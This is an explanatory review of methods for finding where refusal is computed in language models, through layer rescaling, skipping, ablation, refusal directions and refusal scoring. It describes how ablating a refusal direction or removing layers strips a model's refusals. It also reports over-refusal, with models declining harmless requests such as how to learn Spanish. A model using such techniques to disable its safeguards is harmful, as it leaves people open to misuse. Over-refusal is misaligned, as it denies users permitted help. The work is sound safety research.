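# Rescaling, skipping and ablating middle layers to test where refusal sits in a language model

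## Layers, the residual stream and refusal

Safety-trained large language models refuse some requests, usually with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". To find out how this happens, researchers often change part of the network, run it on harmful and harmless requests, and count how many it now refuses. If the count shifts a lot when they change one part and hardly at all when they change others, that part is a candidate for where refusal happens. This requires access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so researchers use open models, most of them small by current standards.

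In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, by 1.2. The number of malicious queries that the model tended to answer fell from 29 to 9. The researchers call the block of middle layers that matters most in such tests the model's "safety layers". The model may compute refusal there, but this result alone does not establish it, because strengthening six layers also changes what every later layer receives. A count of refusals also lumps together the several different computations that "refusal" covers.

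### How a transformer arrives at its first word

Llama-3 and nearly all other chat models are decoder-only transformers. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict one token at a time from those before it. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). In each layer, an attention module adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of a later one. A feed-forward module, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

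Neither module replaces the vector it works on. Each adds something to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and through which all layers pass information. If h(l) is the vector that enters layer l at some position, the vector that enters the next layer is

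h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention module's write (the vector it adds) and m(l) is the MLP's write. Follow the sum through the whole stack and the final vector turns out to be the embedding plus every write of every layer.

Although the residual stream is a running total of what the layers write, it is hard to credit each layer with its share of a refusal, because the writes depend on one another. Each layer computes its write from the total so far, so a change at layer 7 alters the writes of every later layer. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information also stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, so layer 25 can read what layer 8 wrote even if no layer in between used it.

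The modules also do not read the raw vector. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on the first models of that family, describes normalizing the input of each module, and *Llama 2* (2023) keeps the arrangement. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) lists the places where Llama 2 does this: before every attention module, before every MLP, and before the final step that turns vectors into words. The operation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. Written out in full, the two writes are

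a(l) = Attention(norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(norm(h(l) + a(l)))

Normalization divides out the vector's overall length, so doubling everything in the residual stream would leave a module's normalized input practically unchanged. The effect of a write therefore depends on its size relative to what is already in the stream. Li and colleagues omit the normalization from their layer equation, as many papers do. This is usually harmless, but it matters when someone multiplies weights by 1.2.

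The first token of the answer comes from a single vector, the residual stream at the last position of the prompt after the last layer. The model normalizes this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The user's request sits at earlier positions, because chat models wrap each request in a template of fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the answer begins. The last token of the prompt is therefore the same whatever the user asked.

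Li and colleagues base their argument on the fact that, before the first layer, the last position holds the same vector for a cooking question and a malicious one. After the last layer, that position yields "Sure" for the cooking question and "Sorry" for the malicious one. The information that distinguishes the two questions must have reached that position through attention in one or more layers, so one can at least ask which layers those are.

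Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured how much the chat template contributes to refusal by deleting the template tokens that follow the request. On harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat. These tokens therefore contribute to refusal, but the models still refused most harmful requests without them.

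The first word strongly affects the rest of the answer because the model appends each token it produces to the prompt and uses the extended text to predict the next one. An answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

### Safety training, refusal and over-refusal

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained in how to treat requests. Further training turns it into an assistant and teaches it which requests to decline. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes a common form of safety training, in which developers add curated examples that pair unsafe prompts with refusals or safe replies. Other methods train on people's preferences between answers. The base model and its safety-trained version are convenient to compare because they share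 an architecture, so any difference in behaviour must come from the training in between.

Li and colleagues compared the angle between the last-position vectors of two normal queries with the angle between those of a normal and a malicious query. In four safety-trained models, the second angle grew larger than the first somewhere in the middle layers. In the three base models they could obtain, no noticeable gap appeared at any layer. They concluded that the safety layers are a direct result of safety training.

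That conclusion seems too strong, because an average angle can miss information that occupies only a few of a vector's thousands of dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence against it from 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, in which base models already refused to a substantial degree. Safety training may have amplified existing machinery.

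Here, a refusal is an answer that declines the request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) separates full refusal from partial refusal, in which a model, for instance, declines and then answers anyway. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It mostly affects borderline prompts, which are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a running Python process.

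XSTest is the older of the two standard sets of such prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, in ten types that include words with two meanings, figures of speech and violent acts inside video games. They made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing as little of the wording as possible. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. When they removed the model's original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the figures dropped to 14% and 15.6%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the refusal rate depends on the system prompt as well as the weights.

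Those numbers are from 2023, and the test is now largely too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, note that Llama-3-70b handles nearly all 250 safe prompts properly. To build their own, much larger benchmark, they used one language model to generate toxic requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked dangerous, then filtered the results by a vote among three other models. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts. They estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that pass the filter are actually toxic.

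Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts generally also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. An intervention that increases refusals might therefore have made the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, or only more likely to refuse any prompt. The refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, helps separate these two cases because it rises in the first but need not rise in the second.

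Some refusals come from separate filters that companies put around their models, so no experiment inside the main model would find their source. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that screening both requests and answers in English with Llama Guard 3, a classifier, cut policy violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102% relative to the model alone.

### Recognizing harm, deciding to refuse, producing the words

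Suppose that damaging a few layers makes a model stop refusing. Those layers may detect that a request asks for something dangerous. They may instead use that information, and perhaps other information, to determine whether the model refuses. Or they may only produce the wording of the refusal, by raising the scores of "Sorry" and similar openings at the output.

Refusals drop in all three cases, so other measurements are needed to tell them apart. A model that no longer recognizes harm should also do badly when asked directly whether a request is harmful. If the model has lost only its usual refusal wording, it might still decline in odd phrases that a search for "I'm sorry" would miss.

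The claim that a model can recognise harm without refusing, or refuse without recognising harm, is fairly well supported. Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that three chat models answered and harmless requests that the models refused. At the last token of the user's request, the vectors for these cases grouped mainly by harmfulness, so a harmless request that the model would go on to refuse lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the last token of the template, the vectors grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request lay among the refusals. This evidence suggests that over-refusal is often a failure somewhere after recognition.

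Grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues added an intervention. At the end of each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". They then pushed the residual stream along a harmfulness direction, which is the difference between the average vectors of harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. For harmless requests, the replies began to flip from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along a refusal direction, taken at the end of the template, generally left them at "No". The added question helps distinguish the two directions, which are easy to confuse because both produce refusals on ordinary requests.

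This separates harmfulness from refusal by position in the prompt, whereas rescaling experiments concern depth. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines depth in a multilingual model and finds that the middle layers detect harm in much the same way across languages. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm signal at every layer (the cosine never exceeds 0.10, where 0 is exactly perpendicular). The size of that change grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The angle is better evidence than the growth, because some growth is expected in any transformer as writes to the residual stream accumulate with depth.

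*HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are tightly coupled at mid-depth and separate most clearly in the late layers. If the coupling extends to layers 7 to 12 of its close relative Llama-3-8B-Instruct, amplifying those layers could strengthen both recognition of harm and refusal, and we could not tell from the results which of the two reduced the number of answered queries from 29 to 9.

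A model can also lose most of its refusal while still recognising harm almost as well as before. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that a model built to run the same layers several times keeps 96% of its harm detection but only 16% of its refusal gap after one pass.

Deciding is the hardest of the three to locate. One can test recognition by training a simple classifier on the vectors, and read the wording off the output scores, but the decision is whatever happens in between. It may also happen in different places in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that refusal depends specifically on harm in two of them (with causal evidence for only one), on broader moral content in a third, and on one or the other in the fourth, though it is unclear which. The models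 also differ in whether they commit to refusing at the layer where they read the relevant content, commit early, or commit reversibly. Finding the layers that decide in one model is therefore weak evidence about where another model decides.

### The refusal direction

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the residual stream that mediated much of refusal. Adding it made the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. More recent work finds more than one direction. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between them was typically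 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet adding any of the 11 raised refusals and over-refusals in much the same proportion. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, which Joad and colleagues explain by a core of features that all the kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to a style or subject. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Zhang and Sun split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. However many directions there are, finding them doesn't show which layers produce refusal, because any layer can write along them.

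Researchers mostly use three interventions to find the layers responsible for refusal. Rescaling multiplies the weights of a layer or block of layers by a factor α, above 1 to amplify and below 1 to dampen. Skipping passes the residual stream around a layer unchanged, so the layer adds nothing to it. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or the value it takes on another prompt.

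## What rescaling, skipping and ablation do inside the model

Multiplying every weight in a layer by 1.2 makes what the layer adds to the residual stream considerably more than 1.2 times as large, because information passes through several weight matrices in a row and is scaled at each one. Skipping the layer removes its contribution completely. Ablation can change the content of the contribution while leaving its size ordinary. Careful researchers who use different interventions on the same model can therefore end up with different lists of important layers.

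### From a factor on the weights to a factor on the write

A layer in a Llama model has seven weight matrices, four in the attention module (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O) and three in the MLP (W_gate, W_up and W_down). Suppose a researcher multiplies only these seven matrices by α. Let x be the normalized vector that a module reads at some position.

Attention first computes how much token i should take from each token j that it can draw on. It multiplies x_i by W_Q to get a query, multiplies x_j by W_K to get a key, and takes their dot product:

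score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

where d is the length of a key. Each of the two matrices contributes a factor α, so every score grows by α². A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. The ratio between two shares is e raised to the difference between their scores, so multiplying the scores by α² raises that ratio to the power α². If one token had 80% of the attention and another had 20%, a ratio of 4, then at α = 1.2 the ratio becomes 4^1.44, or about 7.4, and the shares become 88% and 12%. Attention gets sharper when α is above 1 and more diffuse when it is below.

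The shares set the proportions in which attention mixes information from different tokens. W_V and W_O each contribute another factor of α as that information passes through them. The attention module therefore adds to the residual stream α² times a mixture whose proportions have also shifted.

The MLP computes

m = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) acts as a gate. W_up and W_down contribute a factor α each. W_gate contributes about one more wherever SiLU is close to a straight line, which is the case for large positive inputs (where SiLU(z) ≈ z) and for inputs near zero (where SiLU(z) ≈ z/2). The MLP's write then grows by about α³. Elsewhere the growth varies. At α = 1.2, where α³ is 1.73, an entry with a gate input of 1 grows 1.82 times, one with a gate input of −1 grows 1.49 times, and one at −2 grows only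 1.21 times. The write's direction therefore changes a little as well as its size.

This calculation treats x as fixed. When the model runs, the attention module adds its enlarged output to the residual stream before the MLP reads from it, so the MLP's input changes too.

| α | Attention scores, and size of attention write (α²) | Size of MLP write (about α³) | An 80% attention share becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
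| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 71% |
| 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 82% |
| 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 86% |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 96% |

All five values of α come from the safety-layer experiments of Li and colleagues. They looked for factors that would change the refusal count but leave the model coherent, and settled on 0.8 for Phi-3-mini, 1.15 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 1.2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At 1.05, the count for Llama-3 stayed between 192 and 199 out of 721 borderline prompts, whichever of four ranges of layers they scaled. At 1.5, with layers 7 to 12 scaled, the same model answered a question about how to kill time by repeating one sentence about trying to make a smile. They advise keeping α close to 1. Small changes in α have large effects because an MLP's write changes with the cube of α, so a factor of 0.8 roughly halves it and 1.5 more than triples it.

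### Which weights the studies multiplied

The exponents depend on which weights are multiplied by the scaling factor, and the published descriptions are vague about this. Li and colleagues describe scaling a layer's "parameters" without naming any matrix.

It is unclear whether the scaling included the normalization gains, RMSNorm's learned multipliers. If the gains also grow by α, then x becomes αx, the attention scores grow by α⁴, the attention write by α³ and the MLP write by about α⁵. At α = 1.2 these factors are 2.07, 1.73 and 2.49, so an experiment described as "scaling by 1.2" might have made the MLP writes about two and a half times as large.

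A different group, Li, Su and colleagues (2026), re-implemented the method in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They describe it as scaling all parameters in the chosen interval and count normalization as part of a layer. Taken literally, their description includes the normalization gains. But people also say "all parameters" when they mean all the weight matrices, so this is at most a hint that the method scales the gains.

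A third group, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), rescaled one layer at a time in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), but their formula and text disagree about what they scaled. The formula multiplies the whole attention and MLP modules by 1 + α or 1 − α. For a given input, that would change each module's write by exactly that factor and leave the attention shares unchanged. The text, however, says they scaled the seven weight matrices. With their α of 0.2, scaling the whole module would make the MLP's write 1.2 or 0.8 times its normal size, while scaling the matrices would make it about 1.73 or 0.51 times. The text is probably the better guide because it names particular matrices.

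A researcher who wants to scale each module's output by a known factor can multiply only W_O and W_down by α. These are the last matrices in the attention and MLP modules, so for a given input each module's output is multiplied by exactly α, and the attention patterns and gate values don't change.

### Normalization turns a change of size into a change of mix

Because RMSNorm divides out the stream's overall length, an enlarged write affects the next module only by changing the direction of the sum.

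If a stream had only two dimensions and was (10, 0) before a layer that writes (0, 3), the sum would be (10, 3), which points 16.7 degrees away from the original stream. Making the write 1.73 times as long would change the sum to (10, 5.2) and the angle to 27.4 degrees. Skipping the layer would leave the angle at 0. At α = 1.5, the write would be slightly longer than the stream and the angle would pass 45 degrees, which makes the garbled answer about smiles less surprising.

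Scaling the layer's write by 1.73 raises the second component by 60% after normalization and lowers the first, which holds the stream's old content, by 7%. Amplifying a layer therefore also dilutes everything that earlier layers wrote, even though it doesn't change that content directly.

Enlarging a layer's write also reduces how far later layers turn the stream. Suppose the layer had written (3, 0), in the stream's existing direction. Enlarging this write would leave the next module's normalized input unchanged, but the stream would be 15.2 long instead of 13. If a later layer then wrote (0, 3), it would turn the stream by 11.2 degrees instead of 13.0. Later writes don't grow with the stream's length, because each module computes its write from a normalized input.

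When refusals rise after amplification, the amplified layers may be contributing directly to refusal, or they may be masking other layers' contributions to answering. The refusal count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Effects compound across a block

When a researcher rescales several layers at once, their effects interact rather than add up. If layers 7 and 8 are both scaled up, for example, layer 7 adds a larger vector to the residual stream. This changes the direction of the stream that layer 8 reads, and layer 8 then processes it with its own enlarged weights.

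Suppose, as a toy example, that each of six layers strengthens some direction in the stream by 10% of its current size, and that this direction is a small enough part of the stream for normalization to make little difference. Over the six layers, the direction grows by 77% (1.1⁶ = 1.77). If every write is 1.73 times as large, each layer adds 17.3% and the direction grows by 160%, about twice as much. If every write is 3.38 times as large, it grows by about 470%.

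Real layers need not reinforce one another in this way. A later layer may write against a direction that an earlier one strengthened, so the effects of enlarging both partly cancel. Layers after the block also react to the change. A large effect from scaling layers 7 to 12 could come mostly from one of the six, from all of them together, or from the reaction of layer 20, and the count for the block can't distinguish these cases.

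### Sensitivity near the normal setting and dependence on the whole layer

Rescaling multiplies what a layer adds to the residual stream by a factor s, so s = 1 is the unmodified model. At s = 0 the layer adds nothing, which is the same as skipping it. Rescaling and skipping can therefore be plotted on one dose-response curve, R(s), the number of refusals at each value of s.

The slope of this curve at s = 1 measures how sensitive refusal is to a small change in the layer. The difference R(1) − R(0) measures how much refusal depends on having the layer at all. These have to agree only when the curve is a straight line. Here are invented refusal counts for two layers where they don't:

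| Factor on the write | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, layer A | 20 | 198 | 200 | 202 |
| Refusals, layer B | 130 | 140 | 200 | 260 |

Changing the scale from 0.8 to 1.2 changes the number of refusals by 4 for layer A and by 120 for layer B, so a rescaling study would pick layer B. A skipping study would pick layer A, because removing it reduces refusals by 180, compared with 70 for layer B. Both results could easily occur in a real model. Layer A might detect dangerous content so strongly that later layers still work well with four fifths of what it usually adds. Layer B might determine the outcome in close cases, while other layers determine it in clear ones. Later layers can also make up for part of what a removed layer would have added, which would make the drop in refusals smaller than that layer's usual contribution.

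LARF's score measures the slope of the refusal count as a layer is rescaled. Li, Li and colleagues run the model with the layer scaled by 1 + α and again by 1 − α, subtract the second refusal count from the first, and divide by α. (Dividing by 2α would give the actual slope, but the ranking would be the same.) They do this for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, keep the larger result, and call the layer with the highest score "safety-sensitive". The name fits, because the score measures sensitivity to small changes in scale rather than the effect of removing the layer. They stopped at 0.2 because many layers stopped following the trends seen at smaller values beyond that point. The curve therefore bends soon after s moves away from 1, so extending the slope to s = 0 would poorly predict the effect of removal.

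Li and colleagues also identified safety layers using scaling factors close to 1, the normal setting. In Phi-3-mini, factors of 0.8 and 1.2 both led to the same block, layers 11 to 15. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on whether one dampens or amplifies the layers, but it doesn't show what the model would do without them.

Removing layers may give a different answer from rescaling them. Li and colleagues describe concurrent work from 2024 in which Wei Zhao and colleagues pruned layers from a model, measured how much safety it lost, and called the most important ones "safety layers". For Llama-2-chat, the two groups' ranges "differ entirely". The difference between slope and total effect could explain this, but the intervention may not be the only reason, because Wei Zhao and colleagues took the few highest-ranked layers wherever they were in the model, while Li and colleagues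 looked for one contiguous block.

Li, Su and colleagues propose that one test of a "safety region" is whether modifying it changes the model's safety behaviour, where the modification can be ablation, scaling or freezing during further training. Layers A and B above could therefore both pass, based on different experiments. Researchers who claim to have located refusal should state which of the two properties they measured, and preferably measure both.

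### What to put in place of the write

An ablation needs a replacement for the write it takes away. The choice matters because a write usually has one part that is much the same on every prompt and another that varies. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), and the layer adds (2, 3) on a harmful request and (2, −1) on a harmless one. The 2 tells later layers nothing about harm. This is what each intervention does to the harmful request:

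| Intervention | Write | Stream afterwards | Angle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | (12, 3) | 14.0° | 12.4 |
| Rescaling, write 1.73 times as large | (3.5, 5.2) | (13.5, 5.2) | 21.1° | 14.4 |
| Skipping, or zero ablation of both modules | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 0° | 10.0 |
| Mean ablation | (2, 1) | (12, 1) | 4.8° | 12.0 |
| Resample ablation | (2, −1) | (12, −1) | −4.8° | 12.0 |

Zero-ablating both modules is the same as skipping the layer. Zeroing only the attention write leaves the MLP running on a stream without that write. Both ablations remove the constant part of a write along with the informative part. Zero is not a neutral replacement, because a working layer practically never writes it. In the example, the stream has length 10 instead of about 12, so later layers' writes carry about 20% more weight than usual.

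Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. The result depends on which prompts the researcher averages over. An average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in the table, carries little information about whether the request is harmful. An average over harmless prompts alone would be (2, −1), which is evidence that the request is harmless, so a fall in refusals would show that the model responds to false information. The average can be a vector that the layer never produces on a single prompt, like the (2, 1) here.

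Resample ablation replaces the layer's write with its write on another prompt, so the replacement is at least something the layer really produces. The matched safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest are useful for this. Putting the harmless write into the harmful request tests whether refusal needs this layer's information. Putting the harmful write into the harmless request tests whether that information is enough to cause a refusal. The tokens of the two prompts have to line up, or the researcher can swap writes only at the template tokens.

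In the toy example, the swap produces exactly the stream of a harmless request. In a real model, the stream would still contain information that earlier layers added about the harmful request, so later layers would receive conflicting information.

Truncation stops the computation after a chosen layer and passes the residual stream straight to the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, which is equivalent to skipping every later layer. If "Sorry" already has the top score after layer 15 of 32, the remaining layers aren't needed to produce it. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because the output of layer 15 may already determine the refusal in a form that only later layers can turn into words.

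### Inputs that later layers never met in training

The later layers were trained on residual streams from the intact model. Rescaling, skipping and ablation all change this input, so refusals may fall because the later layers have lost information about harm, or because they malfunction on input unlike any in their training.

How far the input to later layers strays from its usual range depends more on the details than on the method. Resample ablation with a closely matched prompt usually changes it least, since each layer's output comes from a real run and only the combination is new. Mean ablation keeps the residual stream near its usual length but can remove variation that later layers use for reasons unrelated to harm. Skipping a layer also removes the constant part of its output, and skipping several in a row removes several constant parts, so I expect skipping to disturb the model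 more than either kind of ablation. Truncation leaves no later layers to disturb, but the unembedding matrix then receives a state it was never trained to decode. The effect of rescaling can range from a barely noticeable change at a factor of 1.05 to incoherent output at 1.5.

The repeated sentence about smiles is obviously a malfunction. It is much harder to notice when a model still writes fluently but has become worse at understanding requests, and such a model may well refuse less. Using interventions with different side effects partly addresses this problem. Skipping a layer removes everything it adds to the residual stream, including the part that is constant across prompts. Replacing what it adds with what it adds on a matched harmless prompt keeps that constant part. If both interventions reduce refusals, losing the constant part cannot explain both results. This is stronger evidence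 that the layer carries information about harm than a larger drop in refusals from skipping alone.

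## Counting refusals when the intervention can also break the model

A study that tests many layers on hundreds of prompts produces too many answers to read by hand, so researchers use a program to identify refusals. The program either searches for stock phrases or passes each answer to a second language model, called a judge. Both methods work well on ordinary text from an intact model. But after an intervention, the model may produce text that neither method classifies correctly, so the refusal count can change for reasons unrelated to refusal.

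### Phrase lists and judge models

Searching for phrases works because safety-trained models open most refusals with a few fixed templates. Li and colleagues used this method for their safety-layer counts, but their scoring code is not available, so Li, Su and colleagues wrote their own phrase lists when they tried and failed to reproduce the counts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they searched for "I cannot", "can't", "apologize" and "disagree with".

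Searching for a list of refusal phrases makes errors in both directions. A helpful answer about a program that can't find a file contains one of the phrases, which is a reason to search only the first few tokens. But that shorter search would still count "I can't recommend this, but here is how" as a refusal, and it misses refusals in unusual words. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), which studies small models after some of their layers are removed, reports that its phrase search had missed refusals by Llama-3.2 because that model uses curly apostrophes.

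As a judge, Li, Su and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo. They gave it the request and the start of the answer, and it had to choose between "reject to answer", "follow the instruction" and "not sure". One of the researchers also labelled 100 answers to borderline prompts from each of four models by hand. The table gives each method's agreement with those labels, measured as Cohen's kappa:

| Model | Phrase list | GPT-4 judge |
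|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of answers on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

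Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues used two judge models to check whether each of 260 answers to harmful prompts gave real help. One judge labelled 9 answers as real help and the other labelled 5, and they agreed on all but 4 of the 260 (98.5%). Random labelling at those rates would give 94.7% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.71.

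If a quarter of Llama-3's answers were refusals, a kappa of 0.76 would mean about 9 errors per 100 answers, or about 66 on the 731 borderline prompts that Li, Su and colleagues used. If the scorer makes the same errors at two settings, they largely cancel when the settings are compared. They distort the comparison much more if the error rate changes with the intervention, and Li, Su and colleagues checked the scorer only on answers from unmodified models.

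*Look Before You Steer* (2026) provides evidence that a phrase list's error rate can change as an intervention gets stronger. The study pushed the residual stream along single features at increasing strengths and compared a phrase list with an independent judge on 160 answers. Agreement fell to 60% at a strength of 10 and to 50% at 20. By then the model was repeating itself, and the phrase list counts any text without a refusal phrase as a non-refusal, even if the text is unreadable. The strengths in this study are not comparable to the weight factors in rescaling.

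*What Breaks and What Comes Back* reports a more encouraging result. A researcher labelled 240 answers without knowing whether each came from an intact model or one with layers removed. The corrected phrase search agreed with 92% of the labels (kappa 0.84) and found 88% of the refusals. These figures pool all the models, so they could hide a higher error rate among the most damaged ones.

Human labels are also imperfect. Joad and colleagues had three people label answers to the XSTest prompts, and each pair agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the answers. WildGuard, a classifier, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for a phrase search. But that consensus leaves out the answers on which the annotators disagreed, including the hardest cases, such as answers that comply in part. WildGuard tends to label those as refusals.

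### Harmful prompts, borderline prompts and the refusal gap

Harmful prompts leave little room to measure an increase in refusals, because a safety-trained model already refuses most of them. When Li and colleagues added layer 6 to the amplified block (layers 7 to 12) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model tended to answer 9 malicious queries, the same number as without layer 6. Because that count was already close to zero, they could not tell whether layer 6 belonged to the block. Harmful prompts leave more room to measure the effect of dampening, since refusals can fall a long way.

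They therefore counted refusals of borderline prompts, a number that can rise or fall. They regard over-refusal as a side effect of safety training and expect it to be more sensitive to changes in the safety layers. That is plausible, but the count measures where the model draws the line in unclear cases, not whether it refuses clear ones. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across different models, which doesn't show that the same layers control both rates within one model.

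More refusals of harmless prompts can also mean that the model is misjudging what is dangerous. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, strengthened harm-related features in Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The model then refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

The refusal gap (the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones) is 0 both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that receive real, on-topic help, needs to be measured separately because a damaged model may neither refuse nor help.

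An example from *What Breaks and What Comes Back* shows why the refusal rates and the gap between them both matter. An intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. After layer removal and a round of retraining without safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. The gap only narrowed from 46 to 44 points, so the model still distinguished the two kinds of prompt about as well. But its refusals of unsafe prompts almost halved, which is a large loss of safety for anyone worried about misuse.

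The gap is an imperfect measure of how well a model tells the prompts apart, because it has to shrink as both rates approach 0% or 100%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate discrimination from a general inclination to refuse. If H is the refusal rate on harmful prompts and F the rate on harmless ones, then

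d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means an inclination to refuse. For the Qwen model above, d′ falls from 1.86 to 1.55, while c swings from −0.95 to 0.78. Discrimination did get somewhat worse, but most of the change was in the inclination to refuse. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make these formulas infinite, so the study adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total.

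### A broken model that appears to refuse

Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary chat model with 28 layers, until only a quarter were left. They also tested each version on 120 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The last column shows how many answers to harmful prompts passed a filter for repetitive text. The refusal and compliance figures include only answers that passed.

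| Layers left | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths solved | Passed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 80.3% | 5.3% | +0.750 | 8.9% | 73.3% | 99.6% |
| 21 | 96.5% | 55.6% | +0.409 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 21.9% |
| 14 | 93.8% | 98.4% | −0.046 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 93.5% |
| 7 | 95.3% | 99.4% | −0.041 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 81.5% |

The model with 7 layers solves no maths problems and is scored as refusing nearly every harmless prompt. If it is tested only on harmful prompts, it looks safer than the intact model because it is scored as refusing more and helping less. Azizi and colleagues print a sample output, a string of word fragments that their judge labelled as a refusal. A phrase list would probably have counted it as compliance, because it contains no refusal phrases.

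At 7 layers, the refusal gap exposes the problem. At 21 layers, the maths score shows that the model is broken, since it solved one problem out of 120. The refusal gap makes this less clear, because a value of +0.409, based on 57 harmful and 18 harmless answers, suggests that the model has kept about half of its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Filtering broken text and scoring without any text

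To guard against such errors, Azizi and colleagues used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, including 100 of each from JailbreakBench, a public set that matches harmful and harmless prompts by topic. On those 200 prompts, a model can't produce a large gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests just by refusing to discuss certain subjects.

Their filter for broken text removes an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences have appeared earlier in the same answer, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. They set both limits using answers from models at full depth, and the filter keeps 92% to 100% of those answers. The filter also corrects cases where a judge mistakes broken text for harmful help. One answer stayed on the topic of a harmful request, repeated its own phrases and then ended with the same four characters more than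 180 times. The judge scored it as harmful help, although it contained nothing usable. The filter removed it because 65% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

The filter tests for repetition, so it missed the word fragments from the 7-layer model, which did not repeat. The sample output scored 0.00 on both measures. One could also check whether an intact model assigns the text a very low probability.

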